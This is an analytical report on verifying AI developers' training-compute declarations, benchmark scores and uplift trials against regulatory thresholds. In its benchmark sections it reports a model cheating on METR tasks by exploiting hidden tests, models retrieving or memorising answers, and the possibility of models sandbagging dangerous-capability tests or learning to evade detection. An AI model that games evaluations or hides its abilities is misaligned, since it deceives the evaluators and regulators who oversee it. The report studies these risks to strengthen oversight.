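Regulators could require cloud providers to identify their customers, as banks must do to make money laundering harder. Anyone who rented more than a set amount of computing power would have to prove who they were, who owned them and perhaps what they wanted it for. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a basic version, under which American providers would identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models and report them to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under such a scheme, the regulator would learn who had enough chips for a large run, but not what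 they did with them. The scheme would also miss developers that own their chips, and an EU version would again depend on providers that are mostly abroad.

Regulators could map large computing clusters and their owners using company announcements, compulsory reports and chip makers' sales records, and look for hidden clusters with satellite images or energy data. Few organisations own clusters large enough to train a model above the EU threshold, which makes this more manageable. Erben and colleagues would reserve more intrusive monitoring for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

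It is hard to decide where to set the minimum cluster size. The 2023 order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 chips like those in the invented run. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would pass the EU threshold in about three days. The invented developer's 10,000 chips would not have appeared on the register, although they could pass the threshold in a month. Even 2,048 of these chips, the number in the cluster that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, could pass it in under five months. A register designed for the EU threshold would therefore have to include many clusters far smaller than those covered by the 2023 order, and the regulator would still have to find out what each one had been used for.

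Regulators could also work backwards from a finished model. Models get better at predicting text in a fairly regular way as developers add parameters, data and compute, so researchers can forecast benchmark results. Erben and colleagues suggest reversing the forecast. The regulator would investigate if a model does much better than its declared compute predicts, or if the developer declared nothing. The regulator would not need any secrets from the developer, which is a great advantage.

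But a model that performs better than its declared compute predicts can only be a reason to look more closely. Better data and algorithms let a model do more with less compute, so outsiders can't distinguish a developer that has found an improvement from one that has under-reported. Distillation has the same effect, and the Commission's rules exclude the compute used to train the parent model. Compute is also a poor predictor of performance on any single task. A hundredfold discrepancy might stand out against this variation, but the check would miss the invented developer, which hid less than a third of its total, and any developer that never let outsiders use its model.

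Whistleblowers can already expose either kind of cheating, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and that the companies supplying chips and data centres have staff who might notice an undeclared cluster.

Many of these people will not know that anything is wrong. An engineer may know that the run achieved 40 per cent utilisation without knowing that the legal department declared 28 per cent. Baker and colleagues propose showing employees the declarations that concern their own work, under supervision, so that they can spot a false one. They also suggest that a company should send all relevant staff to equally long private meetings with the inspectors, so that the meetings don't reveal who is a whistleblower. It is uncertain how effective these measures would be, because a company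 could divide the work so that few people saw all of it, and choose those few for their loyalty.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting, introduced in the previous section, is a way to show that a developer's chips had no spare capacity for an undeclared run. Baker and colleagues, writing about agreements between states that may try hard to cheat, describe three ways to do this accounting.

The simplest check compares the hours the chips ran with the hours the declared work should have taken. In the invented run, 10,000 chips ran for 960 hours each, which is 9.6 million chip-hours. The developer declares 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor assumes that a competent team would achieve 40 per cent utilisation, so the declared work should have taken only 6.7 million chip-hours. The developer has to account for the other 2.9 million, which would be enough for a further 0.41 × 10^25 FLOP.

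Under this arrangement, a developer gains nothing by understating its utilisation, because each percentage point it takes off adds to the time it has to explain. This is a considerable improvement on comparing two formulas, but a developer that really achieved only 28 per cent would look as guilty as one that understated its figure. Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor assume an efficiency developers can reach in practice, and that developers who fall short be offered technical help. They admit that the remaining error could be significant.

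An auditor could also try to estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. This is difficult for the reasons already given, and Baker and colleagues note that chips can run at anything from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their peak speed, depending on the task. At best, the auditor might get a list of possible totals, such as one if the chips were training a model and another if they were answering users' questions. The developer would then have to produce the results of one of those tasks.

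The remaining option is to identify a workload by its pattern of power consumption over time. The auditor runs the declared workload on similar chips, records the pattern, and looks for the same pattern in the developer's data centre. Nobody yet knows how easily a developer could run the declared workload in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern, and use the chip-hours it saved for something else.

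All three require far more disclosure than a single compute figure. If a tenth of the chips were used for evaluations that month and another fifth for serving customers, the developer has to declare that work and the auditor has to confirm it, or it will look like unexplained capacity. The auditor also needs meters that the developer can't tamper with, and has to know about all the developer's chips.

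### Signed records from the chips

In principle, the chips could supply the evidence. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme that relies on secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting with any system software except an approved version, and on a secret key stored inside the chip where its owner can't read or replace it. The approved software monitors what the chip does and writes a certificate recording, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. The chip signs the certificate with its key. An auditor can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the certificate since.

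Certificates from every chip would record what the chips ran. An auditor could use them to calculate the number of operations in a training run, which would remove most of the guesswork about utilisation. If the approved software also made it impossible to skip or delete a certificate, the set would be complete as well as accurate, at least for the chips the auditor knew about. Some chips already have features of this kind, and programmers have released a limited version of the certificates as open-source software. A version that could not leave anything out exists only as an outline.

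The main doubt is whether the chips are secure enough, because the developer has them in its own building and can attack them for as long as it likes. Such security features have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's, despite its high security certification, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They think neither the current nor the next generation of AI chips is likely to be robust enough.

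They therefore also consider separate devices that the developer and the auditor could both inspect. A network tap, for example, would record a sample of the data passing between chips. The auditor could then repeat parts of the declared training on a small cluster that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. Such devices could work with some existing chips, but engineers would first have to design and test them and make sure they didn't leak the developer's secrets.

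In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that a determined developer could probably get round both kinds of hardware check until much more research had been done. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were hardly more optimistic about audits of this kind. The methods ready in 2026 are less technical, such as document requests, interviews and whistleblower protection. These can uncover an undeclared run, but they can't prove that none took place.

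### What the public can work out

The public can use very few of these checks. The technical documents that the EU Act requires go to the Commission on request, and the Commission must keep trade secrets confidential.

Some developers publish enough for a rough check. Meta disclosed that it used 16,384 H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the size of the model and its dataset imply about 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would have needed about ten weeks, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues consider usual for the most advanced models. Outsiders can therefore confirm that Meta's figures are consistent with each other, but not that they are true. Meta's account is unusually full, but it still omits details of the training data and the exact timetable.

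Erben and colleagues note that it is unusual for developers to report training compute, and that those who do seldom explain how they arrived at the figure. When newer models began to rely on heavy training in step-by-step reasoning, only DeepSeek, among the developers they considered, gave a detailed account of its methods or of how it had divided its compute. The others included OpenAI and Anthropic.

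The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of notable models and their training compute. Erben and colleagues used its entries to confirm that the two methods give similar results where developers had disclosed the necessary details. For closed models, outsiders have to fill the gaps with leaks and assumptions. For instance, the claim that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips comes from an industry analyst's report. The Commission also has to fill gaps for smaller models. In one example from its guidelines, a model's documentation gives 370,000 hours on H100 chips but no utilisation, so the Commission assumes 50 per cent and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

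The errors grow quickly when more than one input is missing. Suppose an outsider knows that a company used 10,000 H100 chips to train a closed model, but has to assume that training took between 60 and 120 days at a utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent. The total could then be anything from 1.0 × 10^25 to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The outsider could not use that range to confirm a developer's exact figure, or to tell whether a model near the threshold had crossed it.

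A rough estimate may be enough to show that a much larger run crosses a legal threshold. With 100,000 chips, the same assumptions give between 1.0 × 10^26 and 6.2 × 10^26, so even the lowest estimate slightly exceeds the threshold that California, New York and Illinois use. In July 2024 xAI became the first company to assemble a cluster of that size. It could therefore have trained a model above 10^26 within a few months, but it might instead have used the chips for several smaller models.

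Published compute figures also partly settle the disagreement between Brookings and Crowell & Moring over how many models have passed 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released more than a year before California enacted its law, was already within a factor of three of that threshold, so Brookings must be wrong to say the threshold is several orders of magnitude away. Crowell & Moring's "handful" is more plausible, but the public can't confirm it because most developers of closed models don't publish their compute figures.

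## Benchmark scores: what re-running a test can confirm

An outsider can check a benchmark score by giving the model the same test again. In one way this is easier than checking a compute figure, which means reconstructing a training run that is already over. If a developer reports 83 per cent and an independent run gives 82, the outsider has good reason to believe the score without seeing any internal records.

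A benchmark score describes a model under particular test conditions, which can affect the score more than the choice of model does. A second run under different conditions may therefore give a very different number even if the developer reported the first one honestly.

### Five conditions to match

The outsider needs the same version of the model, the same questions, the same harness, the same effort budget and the same grading rule.

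Developers can update a model without changing its name, and a version with safeguards may refuse questions that the tested version answered. Scores can also depend on which company hosts the model. Many outsiders test through an API, which lets their software send questions to a model on someone else's computers. The news site The Decoder reported on tests by Epoch AI and said the choice of API provider caused the widest swings in scores. A provider might, for example, run a compressed copy of the model or cut long answers short.

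The questions may be secret. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Of the 338 problems, 12 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Anyone can test a model on those 12, but this doesn't confirm its score on the other 326. An outsider also can't assume that public questions are as hard as private ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives its model GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 7.8 per cent on that benchmark, but 13.3 per cent on the public set.

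The harness matters most when a model carries out a long task instead of answering a question. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

The effort budget is how long the model may reason, how much text it may produce and how much the tester will spend. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) ran four benchmarks on 33 models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, where random guessing would give about 25 per cent. It did worse than that because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer.

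The grading rule determines what counts as success. In FrontierMath, a model that never submits an answer gets the same zero as one that submits a wrong answer. Other tests give partial credit or deduct points for slow work. An outsider who has all the model's answers but applies a different rule can get a different score.

Even if all five conditions match, the scores may differ by chance, because models don't give the same answer every time. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 43 problems. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of solving each one, its score would typically vary by about six points from run to run. A developer could report 77 per cent and an outsider 84, on either side of a trigger at 80, without either having made a mistake. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but each run costs money.

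The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that outsiders often struggle to get a near-identical model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts. Outside assessors therefore tend to repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

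An outsider can learn a lot without repeating the test if the tester publishes the details. Epoch AI stores the prompt, the model's response and the score for each question in its own runs, and shares the code. Anyone can then look for refusals, unfinished answers and grading mistakes, at least where the questions are public.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on whether a model finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public.

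In July 2026 OpenAI argued that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh every turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, which is known as compaction. On the same public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

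OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported on 3 September that ARC Prize had tested it in two ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the benchmark's "semi-private" games, with costs rounded here to the nearest $100:

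| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

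If a safety framework had a trigger at 80 per cent on this benchmark, Astra would have been below it at every effort level with the Standard harness and above it at every level with the Provider Adapter. An outsider with access to the games could repeat either test and confirm the score, but this would not show whether the trigger had been met unless the framework specified which harness to use.

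The rule should probably name an effort level as well as a harness. If it specified only the Standard harness, a developer that wanted a low figure could truthfully report Astra's low-effort score of 17.5 per cent.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms. For a safety trigger, the higher Provider Adapter score seems more relevant, because anyone who wanted to misuse Astra could use the memory features OpenAI supplies with it. But that score is harder to examine. OpenAI hides the retained reasoning even from ARC Prize, so an outsider can repeat the result but can't fully see how the model reached it. A common threshold would also be less fair, because developers supply different features.

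ARC Prize clearly labelled both of Astra's scores, but journalists still mixed them up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7.

### Three time horizons from the same attempts

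METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, defining length as the time a skilled person needs to do them. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which METR estimates that a model would succeed half the time.

When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

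METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it left them out or counted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Estimate above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated | Yes |

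A trigger set at 40 hours, about a working week, would therefore have fired under two of the three grading rules. Running the test again would not resolve the disagreement, because the estimates differ only in how METR graded the same attempts.

None of the rules is obviously right. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. For a trigger on hacking skills, some of the cheating might be the most relevant evidence, because it shows that the model can find a way around a computer's defences.

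If the trigger specified METR's usual rule, outsiders would still have to agree on which attempts were cheating. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, which can help show what a model was trying to do, but the public would have to judge from Sol's actions. METR also believes the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an outsider who rephrased them might see a different rate.

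A 40-hour trigger would be hard to apply even to a model that never cheated. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and METR considers measurements in that range unreliable. The suite needs more long tasks before anyone can say with much confidence whether a model is above or below 40 hours.

METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used the general trend in AI progress and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgment that depends partly on the developer's own figures, and a trigger would have required a number.

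### Faulty questions and leaked answers

If a test contains errors, an outsider who repeats it exactly will confirm a faulty score. Several prominent benchmarks have turned out to contain serious errors, often after developers had relied on them for a year or more.

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time it released the corrected version in June, it had fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 per cent. In the hardest tier, it changed or removed 19 of 50.

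Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. That is reassuring for someone choosing between two models, but less so for a regulator with a fixed threshold, because correcting the answer sheet could move a model from 76 to 82 per cent.

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real fault in open-source software, and automatic tests check whether the model has repaired it. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers filter out bad problems from an earlier version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.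 They found serious defects in 59.4 per cent of these problems.

In one example, the automatic tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the problem description did not include that name, so a model could fix the fault and still fail. Other tests checked for repairs to faults that the description left out.

If 59.4 per cent of 138 problems were defective, then 82 were, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84 per cent, so a trigger set at 90 per cent might never have fired on a model that hadn't seen the answers. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent.

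Many models' training data included some of the benchmark's problems, because the problems and their solutions are public and developers train models on public software. OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and for certain tasks all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so an outsider who sees only the total can't separate the two effects.

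OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but within months it had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4 per cent). Engineers who looked at the same suspect tasks judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent of all public tasks). The two reviews differed by a factor of two on how often the tests let incomplete repairs pass.

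Models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70 per cent, so the best models must have passed some of them. They may have done so through lenient tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the answers.

Models can also look up the answers during a test. Hyrax (2026), a blog relaying research by the coding company Cursor, reported that 63 per cent of the successful repairs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving the existing fix, online or in the project's history. When Cursor blocked the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Here too, a trigger at 80 per cent would have fired only in the unrestricted set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking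 site Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding similar copying.

The audits show that outsiders can check public benchmarks in depth, given enough skilled people. But publishing a benchmark makes its answers more likely to leak. Private questions leak less easily, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, so even a private benchmark may be more visible to some developers than to others.

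### When outsiders get a different result

According to its developer's own scores, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran its own evaluation and found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's tests differed from DeepSeek's and included benchmarks that are not public. A developer can't choose these for flattering results, and a model is less likely to have seen their answers. The gap shows that a set of accurate scores can give too favourable an impression. Because the tests differed, it doesn't prove that any particular DeepSeek score was false.

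When outsiders repeat the same test, their results agree more closely with most developers' scores. Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA results with its own runs of models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that most matched closely. It concluded that systematic overestimation was rare.

This comparison is good evidence about scores that developers publish to advertise their models, but we can learn little from it about how they would report scores that could trigger a new duty. They would then be tempted to report low scores instead of high ones, and none of these developers would have faced a new duty for passing a certain mark on GPQA.

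### Levels of access

The public can test a model only after the developer releases it, which is too late for a pre-release trigger. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and API customers. The released version also has safeguards, so a low public score on a test of weapons knowledge could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it declined to answer.

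Outside evaluators can sometimes start earlier and see more. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), along with the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness. This access let METR distinguish what Sol could do from what the safeguards allowed. But evaluators usually have only a few weeks and depend on the developer for access. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result of this review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

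Government institutes sometimes test models before release with safeguards switched off. They can also use secret questions on subjects such as weapons, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses the institute's own tests and the developer's reported results, and examines the safeguards separately. An appendix describes the benchmarks and test set-up, so readers can judge the methods. Readers can't repeat tests whose questions are secret, so for those results they have to trust the government instead of the developer.

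Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. A developer could reduce this problem with little effort by publishing the model version, harness, effort budget and grading rule next to each score. Someone with better access could then repeat the test under the same conditions, though the public would still lack access to a model without safeguards.

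### Low scores are harder to confirm

If a model solves a difficult problem without cheating or already knowing the answer, the tester knows that it can solve that problem. Failure is harder to interpret, because it can also result from a poor harness, too little time, or the model recognising the test and behaving differently.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This doesn't establish that Sol deliberately did badly, and its cheating suggests that it was often trying to score higher. But a model that can recognise a test could in principle deliberately underperform on questions about dangerous abilities, and repeating the test would then confirm the misleading score.

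METR was partly reassured by how easy Sol's bad behaviour was to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It said it might worry more if future models appeared better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether a model had improved or was only hiding bad behaviour, evaluators would need much deeper access to the developer's internal systems than they get in an ordinary test before release.

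Benchmarks are awkward inputs to safety triggers because a developer avoids the extra duties by showing that its model scored below the threshold, and a rerun confirms that kind of result least well. Outsiders can improve the evidence by trying several harnesses, allowing more effort, and fine-tuning the model on similar tasks to draw out abilities it doesn't normally display. If the model still fails, they have better reason to think it can't do the task, but no proof.

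### A combined capability score

Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote a proposal for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on how a regulator could use benchmark results to help identify models with the "high impact capabilities" mentioned in the EU AI Act. They combine several benchmarks because a single one may be faulty or unusually suited to one model.

Models that do well on one general benchmark tend to do well on others. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, uses this pattern to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. The researchers put each benchmark's scores on a common scale and then calculated the weights from 33 models. The resulting combination accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in the data:

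S = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

M is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and G its score on GPQA Diamond. L stands for the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark called MATH, and H for HumanEval, a programming test. Each score is a fraction between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, so its combined score is:

1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98

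With unrounded weights the result is 0.99, which the researchers use as an example threshold. The regulator would choose the actual reference model, and by July 2025 the researchers thought a stronger one would be more realistic. A full version would add two tests of longer tasks, one in software repair and one in machine learning.

To save money, the regulator would start with MMLU-Pro and clear any model that scored below 65 per cent. The others would take GPQA Diamond and MATH, and only models that did well enough on those would need the remaining tests. The researchers say these cut-offs are only illustrations.

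An outsider could compute this score for any released model. The questions are public, the formula takes about a minute on a calculator, and the proposal specifies how to run the question-and-answer tests and how many runs to average. As a guide, the researchers suggest avoiding any benchmark that costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Epoch AI already does something similar on a larger scale, and its *Included benchmarks* describes a combined index that draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models.

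A combined score can still be badly wrong. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of the 33 models because of its unfinished answers, while DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, came fifth. R1's score of 49.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro would have excluded it at the first step. The researchers point out this failure and describe the calculation as a proof of concept. But the error was noticed only because R1's score was absurdly low, and a smaller error might have been missed.

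The researchers also added random errors to the scores and found that the order of the models changed little. That finding is less useful for judging a model near the threshold. Mistral Large, for example, scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have matched it with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond.

The combined score and the compute threshold can also give opposite results. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about four times the compute at which the EU presumes high impact capabilities, but its combined score was only 0.52, well below GPT-4o's. If a regulator had used GPT-4o's score as the cutoff, Llama would have been above the compute threshold but below the score cutoff. Both inputs can be checked, but neither measures danger directly.

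Hobbhahn and colleagues expect developers' reputations to discourage deliberate underperformance, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a weak product. This deterrent would be weaker if a developer could submit a low score from the official test and advertise a higher one from its own harness. Their other safeguard seems stronger. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's result counts.

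They recommend updating the benchmarks every six months. Their proposed software test was part of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in February 2026. OpenAI then withdrew its support for the obvious replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, within months. Frequent updates would keep the combined score useful, but they would also make it harder to compare new models with old ones, and harder for developers to know in advance whether a model will score above the threshold.

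### Certificates for scores

Cryptography could let a developer prove a score to outsiders without giving them the model. The developer would first publish a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its weights. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. The benchmark's owner would publish similar fingerprints for the questions, the harness and the grading program, which would fix the test conditions without revealing secret questions.

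A secure chip could then load the model and the test, compare them with the fingerprints, run the test and sign a certificate stating the score. This is the same idea as the signed records of training runs described in the previous section. An outsider could check the signature without seeing the weights or questions. Alternatively, the developer could run the test on ordinary chips and produce a zero-knowledge proof that a model with that fingerprint earned that score.

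Either method would prove which model produced a score and under what conditions. This would rule out a developer inventing a number or secretly testing a weaker model than the one it named. To show that customers are using the same model, the developer would need a further certificate from the computers that serve them.

The certificate would not show whether the test conditions were suitable. ARC Prize could have issued valid certificates for both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, and METR for all three of its time horizons. A certificate would also be valid if the test's answer key were full of errors, or if the model had memorised the correct answers or deliberately done badly. A developer could also run a test twenty times and publish only the certificate for the lowest score, unless the system kept an undeletable record of every run.

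Secure chips need relatively little extra computation, but outsiders have to trust the chips' design, and such hardware has a mixed record. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in the developer's chips, but producing one takes far more computation than running the model. If it took a thousand times as much, a hypothetical but not extreme figure, proving Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, which cost $18,800 to produce, could cost nearly $19 million. The proof would also have to cover the games and every other program the model used, because the score depends on how they responded.

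An outsider can usually repeat a test on a released model for much less than a certificate would cost. Certificates would be more useful when outsiders can't rerun the test, either because the developer uses the model only internally or because the questions are secret.

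## Uplift results: trials and internal productivity figures

An uplift result depends on people as well as a model, so an outsider can't confirm it just by running the model again. Someone has to recruit participants, give the model to only some of them, and see whether that group does better than the rest.

### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers usually assign participants at random to two groups. The control group works with ordinary resources such as a search engine, and the other group also has the model. Graders who don't know who used the model score the work. If 20 of 100 people succeed in the control group and 30 of 100 succeed with the model, the uplift is 1.5-fold. Researchers can also compare completion times. A model that cuts a ten-hour job to five hours gives twofold uplift.

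Trials have to assign participants at random because people who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't. If the most determined participants all chose the model, they might have outperformed the others even without it.

Repeating such a trial costs far more than repeating most benchmarks. Novices are fairly easy to recruit, but a trial for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, would presumably need trained scientists. Laboratory work requires equipment, materials and safety approval. If the organisers withheld the tasks as hazardous, an outsider would have to write new ones, which would make it a different trial. An outsider also needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer may have replaced the model before the trial ends.

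### A laboratory trial that outsiders can inspect

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher, and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

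Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce virus particles. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) succeeded. These numbers are too small to show whether the models helped. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4 per cent would succeed with models and 18.8 per cent without. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

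They then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI models also tended to get further through each task, and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues published enough for outsiders to check much of this. They registered the design before participants began, and the analysis plan before the analysts knew who had used a model. An independent statistician assigned the groups with a program that drew on public random numbers, so outsiders can check that nobody rigged the assignment. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over for testing. The analysis code is public, and anyone can confirm the simplest result from the published counts:

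(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

The researchers also disclosed a change to their success threshold. After the trial, but before they knew who had used a model, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original level, because they had given participants too little DNA to work with. Sceptics can therefore judge whether the change mattered.

Outsiders must still take some of the results on trust. The paper's data statement links to the registered plans but does not mention individual participants' records, and an outsider can't recount the cells. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although funders had no authority over the design.

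Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours altogether. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay alone would be roughly $570,000. Such results also age quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

### Applying a twofold trigger

A safety framework might require stronger safeguards once a model gives novices twofold uplift on laboratory tasks. The estimate of 1.42 is below that level, but its interval extends above it. The true uplift has about a 13 per cent chance of being more than twofold if the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, which fits the researchers' 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit.

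Whether this result triggers the safeguards therefore depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. The safeguards would not be needed if the rule used the best estimate or required strong evidence that uplift exceeded two, but they would be if the developer had to show that uplift was below two. Unless the framework specifies the rule, a developer and a regulator could agree on every figure in the paper and still disagree about whether the safeguards are required.

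If the best estimate stayed the same, the researchers would need about three times as many participants, or some 460, to bring the top of the interval down to two. Even that might not be enough, because part of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, which more participants would not reduce.

The framework would also have to specify what has to double. If a model multiplied a person's chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise almost threefold (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 2.9). The trial found no such gain for the core tasks, but it could easily have missed a gain of that size because there were only nine successes.

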